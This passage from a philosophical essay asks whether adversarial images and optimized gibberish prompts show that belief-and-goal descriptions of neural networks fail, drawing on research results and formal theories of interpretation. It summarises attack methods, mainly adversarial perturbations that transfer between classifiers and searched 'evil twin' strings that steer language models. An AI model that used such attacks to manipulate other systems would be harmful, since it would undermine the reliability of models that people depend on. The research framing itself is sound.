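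Researchers often say that such pictures "transfer", and they disagree about the cause. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists several proposals, including similar learned features, similar decision boundaries and overlap between the regions where different networks err. One group of researchers estimated that the errors near a handwritten digit span about 25 independent directions. The more directions there are, the more likely two networks are to share some, which agrees well with the large continuous regions that Paiton and colleagues later measured.

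How often pictures transfer depends on how the two networks are related. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), pictures made against an ordinary network transfer mainly to closely related networks, such as a larger version of the same design. Networks trained to resist attacks share more errors, even across different designs. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a similar dependence among programs built to detect faked media. Sharing an underlying network mattered most for one type of attack, while sharing training data mattered more for another.

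*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that many transfer experiments allow changes of up to 16/255 at each number and count any wrong label as a success. A change that large may spoil the picture, so that several networks do worse on it for unrelated reasons and the attack only appears to transfer. There is better evidence of a shared weakness when the second network gives the particular wrong answer that the attacker wanted. Zhang and colleagues' attacks had this form.

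These regularities help more with groups of pictures than with single ones. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial picture would fool an unfamiliar model. A bettor who owned a similar network could still do better than Jones by running each picture through it first and not betting when its answer differed from what he saw.

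Dennett allowed that rival observers could tie, but they don't tie here, because one can predict some of the other's errors. Jones can still treat the errors as noise where attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm. But he can't claim that the errors have no pattern, and if networks share errors because they have learned the same features, that pattern may come from what they learned about pictures in general.

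## Do adversarial inputs show that the network follows a different pattern?

Photographs may contain details that people can't see but that go with particular kinds of animal. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers learn to rely on such details, and that attacks usually work by changing them. If so, the altered panda picture contains details that are good evidence of a gibbon in ordinary photographs. GoogLeNet is then following a pattern that people don't use, and its answer "gibbon" fits that pattern, so the network isn't broken. Brown similarly told Jones that what Jones took for noise was really pattern.

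This is plausible because training rewards any clue that improves the score, and ears and tails are only two predictive details among many.

Ilyas and colleagues call any number computed from a picture a "feature". Let the label *y* be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) over ordinary pictures *x* is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every picture. Suppose that a measure of ear shape is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift any feature by 0.1. Ear shape still gives the right answer after the attack. A faint texture that measures 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs is just as reliable on ordinary photographs, but the attacker can reverse its sign. Attacks are thought to exploit brittle features like this texture.

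### A training set in which every label looks wrong

To test whether brittle features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. For each training picture, they then chose a different class and searched for a small change that made the network assign the picture to that class. They stored the altered picture under the new label, so a picture of a bird might be labelled "cat". To a person, every picture in the new training set looks mislabelled.

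Next, they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the correct labels. In one version they chose each wrong class at random, and in another they followed a fixed rule, such as turning every bird into a "cat" and every cat into a "deer". They repeated both on a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures | Correct on ordinary ImageNet pictures |
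| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with wrong labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The results for the fixed rule are lower but better evidence. With random labels, the search may have nudged visible features slightly towards the new class, and a network could learn from those nudges. Gabriel Goh raised this possibility, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that it can happen. Under the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" plainly shows a bird. A network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary birds cats and get every test picture wrong. To recognise ordinary cats, the network had to learn from whatever the search had added to the birds.

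If the search had added only meaningless static that happened to disrupt the first network, the second network would have learned to respond to static, which would not help it recognize cats in ordinary photographs. The added details must therefore have something in common with real photographs of cats.

This also suggests that the details form a real pattern in Dennett's sense. Writing down one of ten equally common labels takes 3.32 bits. If the receiver already has the second network's answers, which are 43.7 percent accurate, correcting them takes about 2.77 bits per label, assuming the errors are spread evenly over the other classes. The saving is small, and the sender must also send the network's weights once, so the description is shorter only for a huge collection of pictures, which Dennett's test allows.

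In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to keep only what an attack-resistant network responds to. A network trained in the ordinary way on the rebuilt pictures had some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found little resistance when they repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network got 2.0 percent of pictures right under a strong attack, compared with 61.6 percent for a network trained directly on altered pictures. They also found that the rebuilt pictures still contained brittle features.

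### Some adversarial inputs teach nothing

Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) showed that the result depends on how one searches for adversarial changes. He looked for changes that would fool one network but not ten others trained in the same way from different random starting points. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with the fixed rule. He tried one limit on the change to each pixel value and another on the overall distance between the two pictures.

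| Limit on the change | Search | Attacks that fool a fresh network | Correct labels after training | Shifted labels after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each pixel value | standard | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Each pixel value | Nakkiran's | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Overall distance | standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall distance | Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's altered pictures fooled their target about 99 percent of the time, but a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about ordinary cats. It learned from the visible shapes instead and classified birds as cats. The target's errors therefore look like accidents of its own weights. The table also shows that with a limit on each pixel value, the new network learned more about visible shapes than about hidden details even when the pictures came from the standard search. Engstrom and colleagues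 report the opposite result in their own experiments, so the outcome seems to depend on the details of the attack.

He also built a case in which the data contain nothing brittle to learn. Each picture was all black or all white apart from slight noise, and a simple rule could tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9, on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white). But a tenth of the labels in the training set were wrong. After one pass through the data, the network was robust. After it had trained long enough to memorise nearly all of the labels, changing the pixels by 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

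Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial inputs of this kind exist, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial inputs exploit useful features. They claim that fixing such accidents won't remove the problem, because an accurate network would still have learned brittle features. That is compatible with Nakkiran's results, but it means we can't tell which explanation applies to a picture just from the fact that it fools a network.

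Crawford and colleagues offer a way to check. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and measured how much each altered picture changed the copies' answers. If an alteration changes only the attacked network's answer, it probably exploits an accident. Small alterations often changed only that network's answer, while larger ones mostly affected the copies too. The researchers also tested both kinds of picture with ordinary editing, such as flipping, cropping, slight rotation or a shift in colour. Afterwards, 95.1 percent of the pictures from a standard attack kept the wrong label, compared with 3.9 percent of those made to fool only one network, and 85.7 percent of the latter went back to the right label. The researchers expect a continuum between the two kinds. GoogLeNet's panda might lie anywhere on it, and because the alteration was so small, it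 may contain no real evidence of a gibbon.

### Did the second network learn about animals or about the first network?

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, until it got 63.1 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures right. He had it label the 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, leaving the pictures themselves unaltered. A new network trained only on those pictures and their wrong labels got 49.7 percent of ordinary test pictures right. Wallace thought the mislabelled pictures revealed more about the first network than about the objects pictured, such as cats.

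Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. He got the same effect with pictures unrelated to the task. He had a network trained on handwritten digits label pictures of clothes, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothes and these labels then read 91 percent of real handwritten digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. If the first network mistakes a horse in a green field for a frog, the second network can learn from that label that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is true often enough to help on new pictures. They add that imitation alone can't explain the results, because the second network learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's pictures, which were also labelled with the first network's answers.

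The reply works for prediction, since neither network had trained on the test pictures and the second still did well on them. But Wallace's pictures of clothes show that a picture can carry information about a category without containing anything of that category, as a dress has no eight in it. The altered picture of a bird might similarly contain no trace of a cat, only something that the first network processes the same way as a cat.

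The definition of a feature is too broad to settle this, and Nakkiran calls it vacuous. Someone can take a sound measure of ear shape and add a second term that is zero in every natural photograph but jumps when an attacker changes a few pixels. The definition counts the sum as a useful brittle feature, although only the ear measure is useful. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their definition permits such hybrids, but they point out that the mislabelling experiment rules them out as the whole explanation. An attack on a hybrid would change only the useless term, so the second network would learn to associate the unchanged ears with the wrong label.

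### Buckner's third possibility

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks the dispute leaves out an option. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), he argues that a detail may be an artefact that the processing of the data regularly produces, rather than random noise or a feature of the thing in the picture. For example, a lens flare can appear in a photograph as a row of glowing discs. The light and the lens produce the flare together, so it shows where the light is, even though there were no discs in the room.

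Buckner gives the example of a forest in Germany where he used to cycle. Sunlight flickering through the trees gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day. But his visual system produced the aura in response to the flicker, and nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

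Networks could contain artefacts of this sort, but people's failure to see the details isn't enough to show it. Some birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. People can also recognise some of the details. Buckner describes experiments by Zhou and Firestone in which people looked at images that had fooled a computer, many of which seemed to be nonsense, and picked the computer's label from a list more often than chance. A person can notice that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but an image classifier has no separate way to report a resemblance.

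Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with many different methods, because an artefact of one method should disappear under another. The fact that altered pictures fool several networks is some evidence against an artefact, but most of those networks are built similarly and could share one, just as many cameras produce lens flares. He also suggests asking what happens if we intervene. For example, taking medicine for the aura changes nothing in the forest. For a brittle feature, we would change the animal and see whether the detail changes with it, which is difficult when nobody knows what property of the animal the detail might reflect.

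An artefact can still be a real pattern on Dennett's test. Lens flares, for example, help predict where the lamps are, so someone can win bets with them. A flare stops being a good sign of a lamp if someone paints flares on the picture, but a viewer who knows how flares arise will know when to stop relying on them. If brittle features are artefacts, "the network responds to *F*" might be an excellent description of its answers, including the wrong ones, but we can use *F* to learn about animals only as long as nobody interferes with the picture.

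Buckner goes further and doubts that there is usually a fact about what an adversarial picture "really" shows, because its only purpose is to make people and networks disagree. This seems right for computer-generated nonsense images, but not for the panda. That picture was originally a photograph of a panda, and the attacker's changes didn't affect which animal was photographed.

### Features that interfere with one another

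In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose a specific way such artefacts could arise. Researchers who study the inside of networks often treat a feature as a direction in the space of numbers that a layer passes on. A layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most pictures, the network can fit in many more directions that are nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. But switching on one feature then slightly raises the readings of others.

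Suppose a hundred features unrelated to gibbons each overlap with the "gibbon" direction by 0.05, and the network has learned to ignore gibbon readings under 0.3. An ordinary picture activates three of these features at strength 1, which adds 0.15 to the reading. An attacker who raises all hundred by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5, and the network registers a gibbon.

Elhage and colleagues proposed this link in 2022 based on experiments with very small networks, which Gorton and Lewis later extended. Each network had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks pack in more features when those features are rarer in the data, so the researchers trained 30 networks, varying the chance that a given feature was present from 100 down to 10 percent. They then allowed an attacker to change each input by a tenth of its typical size. The more tightly a network packed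 its features, the more vulnerable it was, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack, although vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension in opposite pairs. Training on attacked inputs made the networks pack features less tightly, with about half as much overlap between them on average.

In ResNet18, a real image classifier, nobody can set the amount of packing or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. It rebuilt the activity of attack-resistant versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which suggests that their features were less tightly packed. In the last layer they examined, an ordinary picture activated about 126 features. A strong attack raised this to 351, but a weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. They acknowledge that they can't say how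 much of a real network's vulnerability comes from interference.

This account conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who hold that the altered picture contains brittle details that also occur in photographs of gibbons. If interference is the cause, the picture may instead contain faint traces of many unrelated things, which the network classifies as a gibbon only because its storage is crowded. The pattern would then be an artefact in Buckner's sense.

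In the toy networks, interference must be the cause, because no feature in the data was a clue to any other. The results for ResNet18 are less decisive, because training on altered pictures may make a network drop its brittle features. It would then have fewer features to store and be less crowded, even if Ilyas and colleagues were right. The mislabelling experiment is harder to explain by interference. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks encode mixtures of "genuinely useful circuits", from which a second network can learn. But the second network starts with random weights, and it is not obvious why training on pictures of birds with traces of unrelated features would help it recognise cats, unless photographs of cats contain similar traces. Interference and brittle features may both contribute, perhaps in the same picture.

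### Prompts that only a model can read

Something similar happens with text. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for strings that would make a language model likely to produce the same responses as readable prompts. Many prompts had such a "twin", which looks like gibberish but makes the model behave much as the original does. Twins found with one model also worked on others.

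*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports a parallel to the mislabelling experiment. The researchers took LIMA, a small collection of instructions with good answers, and replaced the instructions with unreadable equivalents found by search. They trained three models on the result and compared each with the same model trained on the original collection. On ordinary requests, the models trained on the unreadable instructions won 49.78, 47.13 and 52.22 percent of the comparisons, where 50 percent would be a draw.

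The parallel is weaker than it looks, because in the picture experiment everything a person could see pointed to the wrong label. Here the answers were still the good ones from LIMA, and a model can learn a lot about answering well from good answers, whatever comes before them. The models may also read the gibberish in roughly the way a person reads a badly garbled telegram. The same work concludes that they pick out the relevant tokens, ignore the rest and infer the meaning from context.

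Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, came to a similar view after studying machine-made prompts for six language models. The last token was often intelligible and had a strong effect on what the model wrote. Experts who knew the outcome could reliably identify the tokens that mattered most. Some changes to these prompts had similar effects when made to ordinary text, so the prompts probably exploit the way models process language in general.

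If all we know is that the string produces summaries, saying that the model "takes the string to be a request for a summary" is as empty as ascribing beliefs to Dennett's lectern, because the search selected the string for producing summaries.

### Bennett's unity condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett complains that Dennett lets people take the intentional stance towards anything, even a thermostat. Bennett argues that talk of beliefs and goals is legitimate only if it unifies episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common.

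Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, and adding "it wants food and thinks there is some nearby" explains nothing more. Another animal digs, climbs, chases or waits, depending on what it sees, hears and smells. These situations have in common only that the animal can do something in them to get food, and its movements are alike only in that they tend to succeed. Without the idea of getting food, we couldn't say what the episodes have in common or predict that the animal "will go after that rabbit somehow".

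Ordinary requests to a chat model can meet this condition. People ask for summaries in many wordings and languages, and the right response is a different text each time. No description simpler than "the model does what the user asked" covers all of these cases. An unreadable string belongs with them if the model still treats it as a request in situations that weren't used in the search for the string. Someone could put a different article after the string, add a sentence asking for the answer in French, or ask the model afterwards what it had been told to do. If the model summarises the new article, switches to French and reports that it was asked for a summary, we can predict these results by assuming that it understands the string as a request for a summary, but not from how the string was found. If the string works only with the article used in the search, the model is closer to the creature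 with the tentacles.

Showing that a string works on several models can't replace this test, since two animals can respond to the same chemical. Passing the test also doesn't explain why one piece of gibberish works and another doesn't, so we have to look at the model's design, as we did with the panda. Strings in which a reader can pick out the important words are an exception, because the model's behaviour then needs no more explanation than a person's response to a note with half the letters smudged.

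Bennett also allows for error. An animal may snap at something inedible because, given its senses, the situation is relevantly similar to ones in which it could get food. The same idea separates two kinds of altered picture that look the same to us. If an alteration adds details that also occur in photographs of gibbons, then the picture really is similar to those photographs, given what the network can detect, and saying that the network took it for a gibbon tells us more than what the output was. Nakkiran's pictures lack this similarity. They fool only one set of weights, and we could call them "relevantly similar" only if we took the phrase to mean "gets the same answer".

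Even in the favourable case, GoogLeNet does poorly on the other half of Bennett's condition, which concerns what the system does. It always responds to a supposed gibbon with the same label, unlike a chat model, whose answers vary. Bennett holds that ascribing beliefs can be more or less justified, and on that scale GoogLeNet is nearer to the thermostat.

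## Can a description in terms of beliefs and goals hold for only some inputs?

Someone could claim only that GoogLeNet recognises pandas in unaltered photographs. The altered panda would then not be an exception, because the description doesn't cover it. Similarly, an engineer's claim that a bridge can carry forty tonnes isn't refuted if the bridge collapses under sixty.

It is normal for a description of a bridge to hold only under some conditions, but it is more doubtful that a description in terms of beliefs and goals can be limited in this way, because people ascribe beliefs and goals partly to predict what a system will do in situations new to it.

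### Limits that Dennett already accepts

In 1971, Dennett imagined explorers on a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply and decay. The explorers have reason to think that natural selection shaped these creatures, and Dennett wrote that evolved creatures respond appropriately to the more common events around them. He thinks the explorers can work out what helps and harms the creatures, ascribe matching beliefs and desires, and make predictions "reliable enough to be useful". Their confidence rests on selection, so it should extend only to the kinds of events the creatures evolved to handle. They have no grounds, for example, for expecting a sensible response if they shine a laser at one of the creatures.

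*Real Patterns* has a more exact example, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Horton Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every tick, if exactly three of a cell's eight neighbours are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid and has no exceptions.

Some arrangements of cells behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears one step along the diagonal every four ticks, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. People who know these objects can predict what will happen without calculating any cells. But Dennett points out that their generalisations need a clause such as "provided nothing encroaches", because stray debris can wreck either one.

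In principle, someone could build a whole computer from such parts and have it play chess. An observer who knew which arrangements stood for which moves could then predict the next move by asking what a good player would do. Dennett says this is risky because the chess program may be far from rational, and because debris may drift in and "break" the computer before the game is over.

GoogLeNet was intact when it answered "gibbon", unlike a computer damaged by debris. An adversarial input is more like a legal but peculiar move by the opponent that leads a working program to play badly, so it belongs under Dennett's other risk. The clause about encroachment shows that a description can have conditions attached and still capture a real pattern, but it doesn't cover GoogLeNet's error on the altered panda image.

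Dennett remarks that engineers still use Newton's mechanics, although Einstein's is more accurate. Newton's mechanics also has a limit. Its formula underestimates an airliner's momentum by less than one part in a trillion. The error is about 0.5 percent at a tenth of the speed of light, and at nine tenths the formula gives less than half the true momentum. An engineer can calculate the percentage error from the speed alone, and so knows beforehand when to stop using the formula.

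It would be useful to have a measure that limits the claim "GoogLeNet names the animal" to certain images, as speed limits where Newtonian mechanics applies. The size of the alteration to an image doesn't do this, because heavy random noise often disrupts the classification less than a faint change found by search.

### The wasp at the burrow

For thirty years Dennett used the digger wasp *Sphex* as an example of behaviour that looks sensible only in some circumstances. He took the example from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls the cricket in. She seems to want a safe place for her eggs and to be checking that she has one. But if someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to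 check again. In Wooldridge's account, this happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

The person who moves the cricket is much like someone who attacks a classifier, because he leaves the wasp unharmed and picks a circumstance in which the description fails. The French naturalist Henri Fabre devised the test and reported it in 1879. He concluded that instincts suit natural conditions perfectly and cannot cope with artificial ones. If he was right, descriptions of what the wasp wants would have a clear limit, since they would hold only in natural conditions.

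In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traces the anecdote back to its origin and shows that the evidence is much more mixed. Fabre found another colony of the same species in which wasps stopped repeating the visit, the first of them after he had moved her prey two or three times. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and each time she pulled her prey straight in after four to seven moves. Later observers got up to twenty repeats from one species and only three or four from another. In 1985 Jane Brockmann reported on 31 wasps, whose prey she moved to up to fifteen different spots. Twelve repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

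Going back inside may also be more sensible than it looks. Some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can seize the prey from the right side. Prey can get stuck if a wasp pulls it in backwards. Parasites are also common, so a second inspection may be useful. Prey sometimes goes missing without an experimenter, as when a caterpillar slides down a sandy slope, so the test is less artificial than Fabre thought. What looks like a failure of good sense may partly reflect the observer's mistake about the purpose of the visit.

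A wasp that repeats herself fifteen times still fails at only one small step. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends found that a related species tends several nests at once. When the wasp inspects a nest, what she finds there affects how many caterpillars she brings for the rest of that day and even the next. "She brings her young what they need" describes this well, whatever she does when someone moves a caterpillar. Keijzer complains that philosophers and cognitive scientists still treated the cricket test as proof that insects are rigid automata.

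GoogLeNet fits the anecdote better than the wasps do, since it would answer "gibbon" on the fortieth showing as well.

### Reading beliefs into a machine

With the wasp, observers have to judge which circumstances a description was meant to cover. In one formal theory, the beliefs that the observer ascribes determine which circumstances are covered. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask when someone may ascribe beliefs and goals to a machine whose workings are fully known. They start from Dennett, but they test whether the ascription is consistent with everything that happens inside the machine instead of whether it improves prediction.

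Their machine has a set of internal states. Each input moves it to a new state, and each state has a fixed output. To interpret it, an observer needs three things:

- a model of a world with hidden states, which gives the probability of each next hidden state and each next input;
- a map ψ that assigns a belief to every internal state *m*, in the form of probabilities for the hidden states;
- a reward for each combination of hidden state and output, which represents the machine's goal.

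A problem of this form is called a "partially observable Markov decision process", the POMDP of the title. The interpretation is acceptable if it meets two conditions. First, the beliefs must change by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. Second, the output in every state must maximize long-run reward, given the belief that ψ assigns to that state.

Suppose the machine is in state *m*, receives input *i* and moves to state *m*′. Let *P*(*i* | *m*) be the probability of that input under the beliefs ascribed to *m*, and *P*(*h*, *i* | *m*) the probability that this input arrives and the next hidden state is *h*. The condition on beliefs is that, for every *h*,

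*P*(*h*, *i* | *m*) = ψ(*h* | *m*′) × *P*(*i* | *m*).

If the input has a probability above zero, dividing both sides by that probability gives Bayes' rule, so the belief in the new state must be *P*(*h*, *i* | *m*) / *P*(*i* | *m*). But if the input has a probability of zero, both sides are zero whichever state the machine moves to, so the move can't violate the condition. Biehl and Virgo accept this result. If an input is impossible under an interpretation, they write, the interpretation "should tell us nothing about this situation".

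Virgo, Biehl and McGregor had already named such inputs "subjectively impossible" in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). These inputs may occur, but according to the interpretation, the machine is certain that they won't.

Biehl and Virgo don't require the machine's model of the world to be true either. The ascribed beliefs must be consistent, but a machine with a false model can reason consistently to a false conclusion. Mislabeling a picture is therefore not enough to rule out an interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals.

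To show that some machines meet the definition, they build one from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in the 1970s. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states. Both of its inputs always have a probability above zero, so neither is exempt, and every move the machine makes tests the interpretation.

### A coin that lands the wrong way

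A smaller machine shows how far the exemption goes. Before each toss of a coin, it outputs "heads", "tails" or "pass", and after the toss it receives the result. An observer proposes that the machine's goal is to collect points, with 1 for a right call, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The observer also proposes that the machine starts out certain that the coin is rigged to land the same way every time, and thinks heads and tails equally likely.

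Before the first toss, the machine should pass, because a call would earn an average of −0.5 points (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2). If the coin lands heads, the machine must then be certain that the coin always lands heads, and it should call heads.

Then the coin lands tails. The ascribed beliefs gave this outcome a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero. The machine can therefore move to any of its states without contradicting the observer's interpretation. It can call heads again, switch to tails or pass.

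However, the exemption lasts for only one step. The interpretation also assigns a belief to the new state, the output has to suit that belief, and later tosses count as usual. For example, if the machine passes, it must think both kinds of rigged coin are fairly likely, because otherwise it would make a call. The next toss should then make it certain again. A machine that kept passing forever would refute the interpretation, even though its first pass was allowed.

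Now suppose the observer allows for a fair coin, so that the machine starts with a probability of 2 percent that the coin is fair and 49 percent for each kind of rigged coin. After one heads, the probability is 98 percent that the coin always lands heads and 2 percent that it is fair, so the machine should still call heads. The probability of tails on the next toss is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percent. If the coin does land tails, Bayes' rule requires the machine to become certain that it is fair, because only a fair coin could have produced both results. Calling a fair coin loses half a point on average, so the machine must pass from then on. If it calls heads instead, the observer was wrong about its beliefs or its goal.

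| Starting probability of a fair coin | Probability of tails after one heads | Required belief once tails appears | Permitted output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | none | heads, tails or pass |
| 2% | 1% | certainly fair | pass |
| one in a million | one in two million | certainly fair | pass |

Making the fair coin rarer doesn't restore the exemption. If the chance of a fair coin is one in a million, tails is far more surprising, but the machine still has to reach the same conclusion. An observer who ascribes beliefs runs the greatest risk of being wrong when something unlikely happens, because the beliefs then have to change most.

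### Is the altered panda impossible or only unlikely?

To apply this to GoogLeNet, someone has to say what the network expects pictures to be like. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which builds on the same approach, stresses that the observer, not the system, chooses the interpretation map. A natural choice would be that GoogLeNet expects a photograph of a panda to have a panda's shape and colours, with a little camera noise.

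Suppose this noise moves each of the picture's 150,528 numbers one step up or down, with equal chances. The probability of getting exactly the altered panda from the original photograph is then 1 in 2 to the power of 150,528. Every other noisy copy has the same probability, including all those that GoogLeNet labels correctly, so the low probability doesn't make the altered panda impossible. If such odds were enough for an exemption, nearly every photograph ever taken would be exempt. The altered panda is therefore a possible input under these beliefs. It is as good evidence of a panda as any other copy, so the answer "gibbon" refutes the interpretation.

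The observer could keep the description by attributing to the network a certainty that this one copy will never turn up, though the copies around it might. Nothing about cameras or pandas supports such a belief, and the observer would be adding it only to account for the wrong answer.

Another option is to change the model of the world we attribute to the classifier, so that the faint details in the altered picture count as evidence of a gibbon. "Gibbon" then follows from the model, though the model is false. But this replaces the original description, as Ilyas and colleagues did, rather than limiting it to some inputs. Allowing such changes is also risky, because an observer can provably read any deterministic behaviour as goal-directed.

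For a language model, an observer's choice of which beliefs to attribute is less arbitrary, because the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The formula that turns its scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, apart from rounding. If the observer takes these probabilities as the model's beliefs about what it will read, no string of tokens is impossible. Optimised strings are then only very unlikely, so they don't qualify for the exemption. Glitch tokens come closest to being impossible, but even their probability is above zero.

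Biehl and Virgo's theory covers only machines that follow Bayes' rule exactly, and they say they made this and other assumptions for precision, not realism. A trained network is unlikely to meet the definition on any inputs. The coin example still shows that it is a mistake to excuse a failure just because the input was improbable, and this mistake is easy to make about real systems.

### Descriptions that are exact for some of the inputs

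Researchers have measured how much more accurate a description of a network's inner workings becomes when it covers fewer inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. It learned to do this perfectly, but nobody knew how. It might, for example, add the first two numbers and then the third, or hold all three separately until the end. Each of these proposals is a causal model, which specifies the quantities the network computes on the way to its answer and how each depends on the others.

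To test the proposal that the network adds the first two numbers before adding the third, the researchers look for a part of its activity that could hold the sum of the first two. They run the network on one problem, such as 4 + 2 + 8, and replace that part with its value from another, such as 3 + 9 + 7. If the part holds the sum of the first two numbers, the swap changes it from 6 to 12, and the network should answer 20 instead of 14. The share of these swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how accurate the proposal is.

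In the first few layers the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 the network had finished the addition. In the layers between, every informative proposal worked for some swaps and failed for others. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a proposal that passes 70 percent of its tests is mostly right or a completely misleading account of what the network does.

An earlier answer was to look for the inputs on which a proposal never fails. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and three colleagues searched 1,000 examples from a language task for the largest group in which the swap worked in both directions between every pair. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group.

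The method lets the researcher choose how accurate a proposal has to be, and it assigns different inputs to different proposals. Any inputs left over go to a "trivial" model, which is just the claim that the answer depends on the whole input. That claim is always true, but it doesn't explain how the network reaches the answer. Coverage is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small learned to work out whether short logical expressions such as "not (A and not B)" are true. There are only 64 such expressions.

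| Required accuracy | Coverage of single proposals | Coverage of combined proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | about half or less | 75% for one combination, 88% for another |
| 80% | all inputs | all inputs |

The failed swaps are the same in both rows and are only counted differently. A researcher who tolerates failure in one swap out of five can say that a single proposal describes the network on every input, with some noise, while one who tolerates no failures has to exclude at least about half of the inputs or use a more complicated description to cover some of them. To that extent, noise and a limited input domain are two ways of accounting for the same failures. Observers of GoogLeNet make a similar choice when they decide whether their description should cover adversarial pictures.

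The comparison with GoogLeNet has limits. GPT-2 small gave the right answer on every input, so it handled the inputs that a proposal doesn't cover correctly, but in some other way. The proposals also describe steps in a calculation, which makes them descriptions from the design stance.

More importantly, the method gives no general rule for which inputs a description fits. To illustrate the idea, Pîslar and colleagues imagine a network that adds the first two numbers first whenever the first number is 3 or less. Anyone could apply that rule to a new problem without looking inside the network. Their actual procedure instead picks out inputs one at a time, after testing which swaps work. This is harmless when there are only 64 inputs and the researchers have tried them all. For photographs, it would produce a list of pictures on which a description had already succeeded, with no guidance about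 whether it would succeed on a new one.

### A believer ought to cope with something new

Dennett's argument against Skinner gives a reason to distrust any limit on an ascription of beliefs, even a carefully drawn one. Suppose someone uses food to train a mouse to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose, then moves the bar an inch further away, so the mouse can no longer reach it in four steps. If the training had merely linked a stimulus to a set of movements, the mouse would take its four steps and jab its nose into the air, but everyone expects it to take a fifth step.

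The description "the mouse wants the food and thinks that pressing the bar will produce it" is useful because it lets an observer predict that fifth step. If the observer limited the description to bars at the usual distance, it would still fit everything the mouse had done so far, but so would a record of the movements. Altering the panda image is like moving the bar very slightly, and GoogLeNet's error is like the mouse jabbing at the air.

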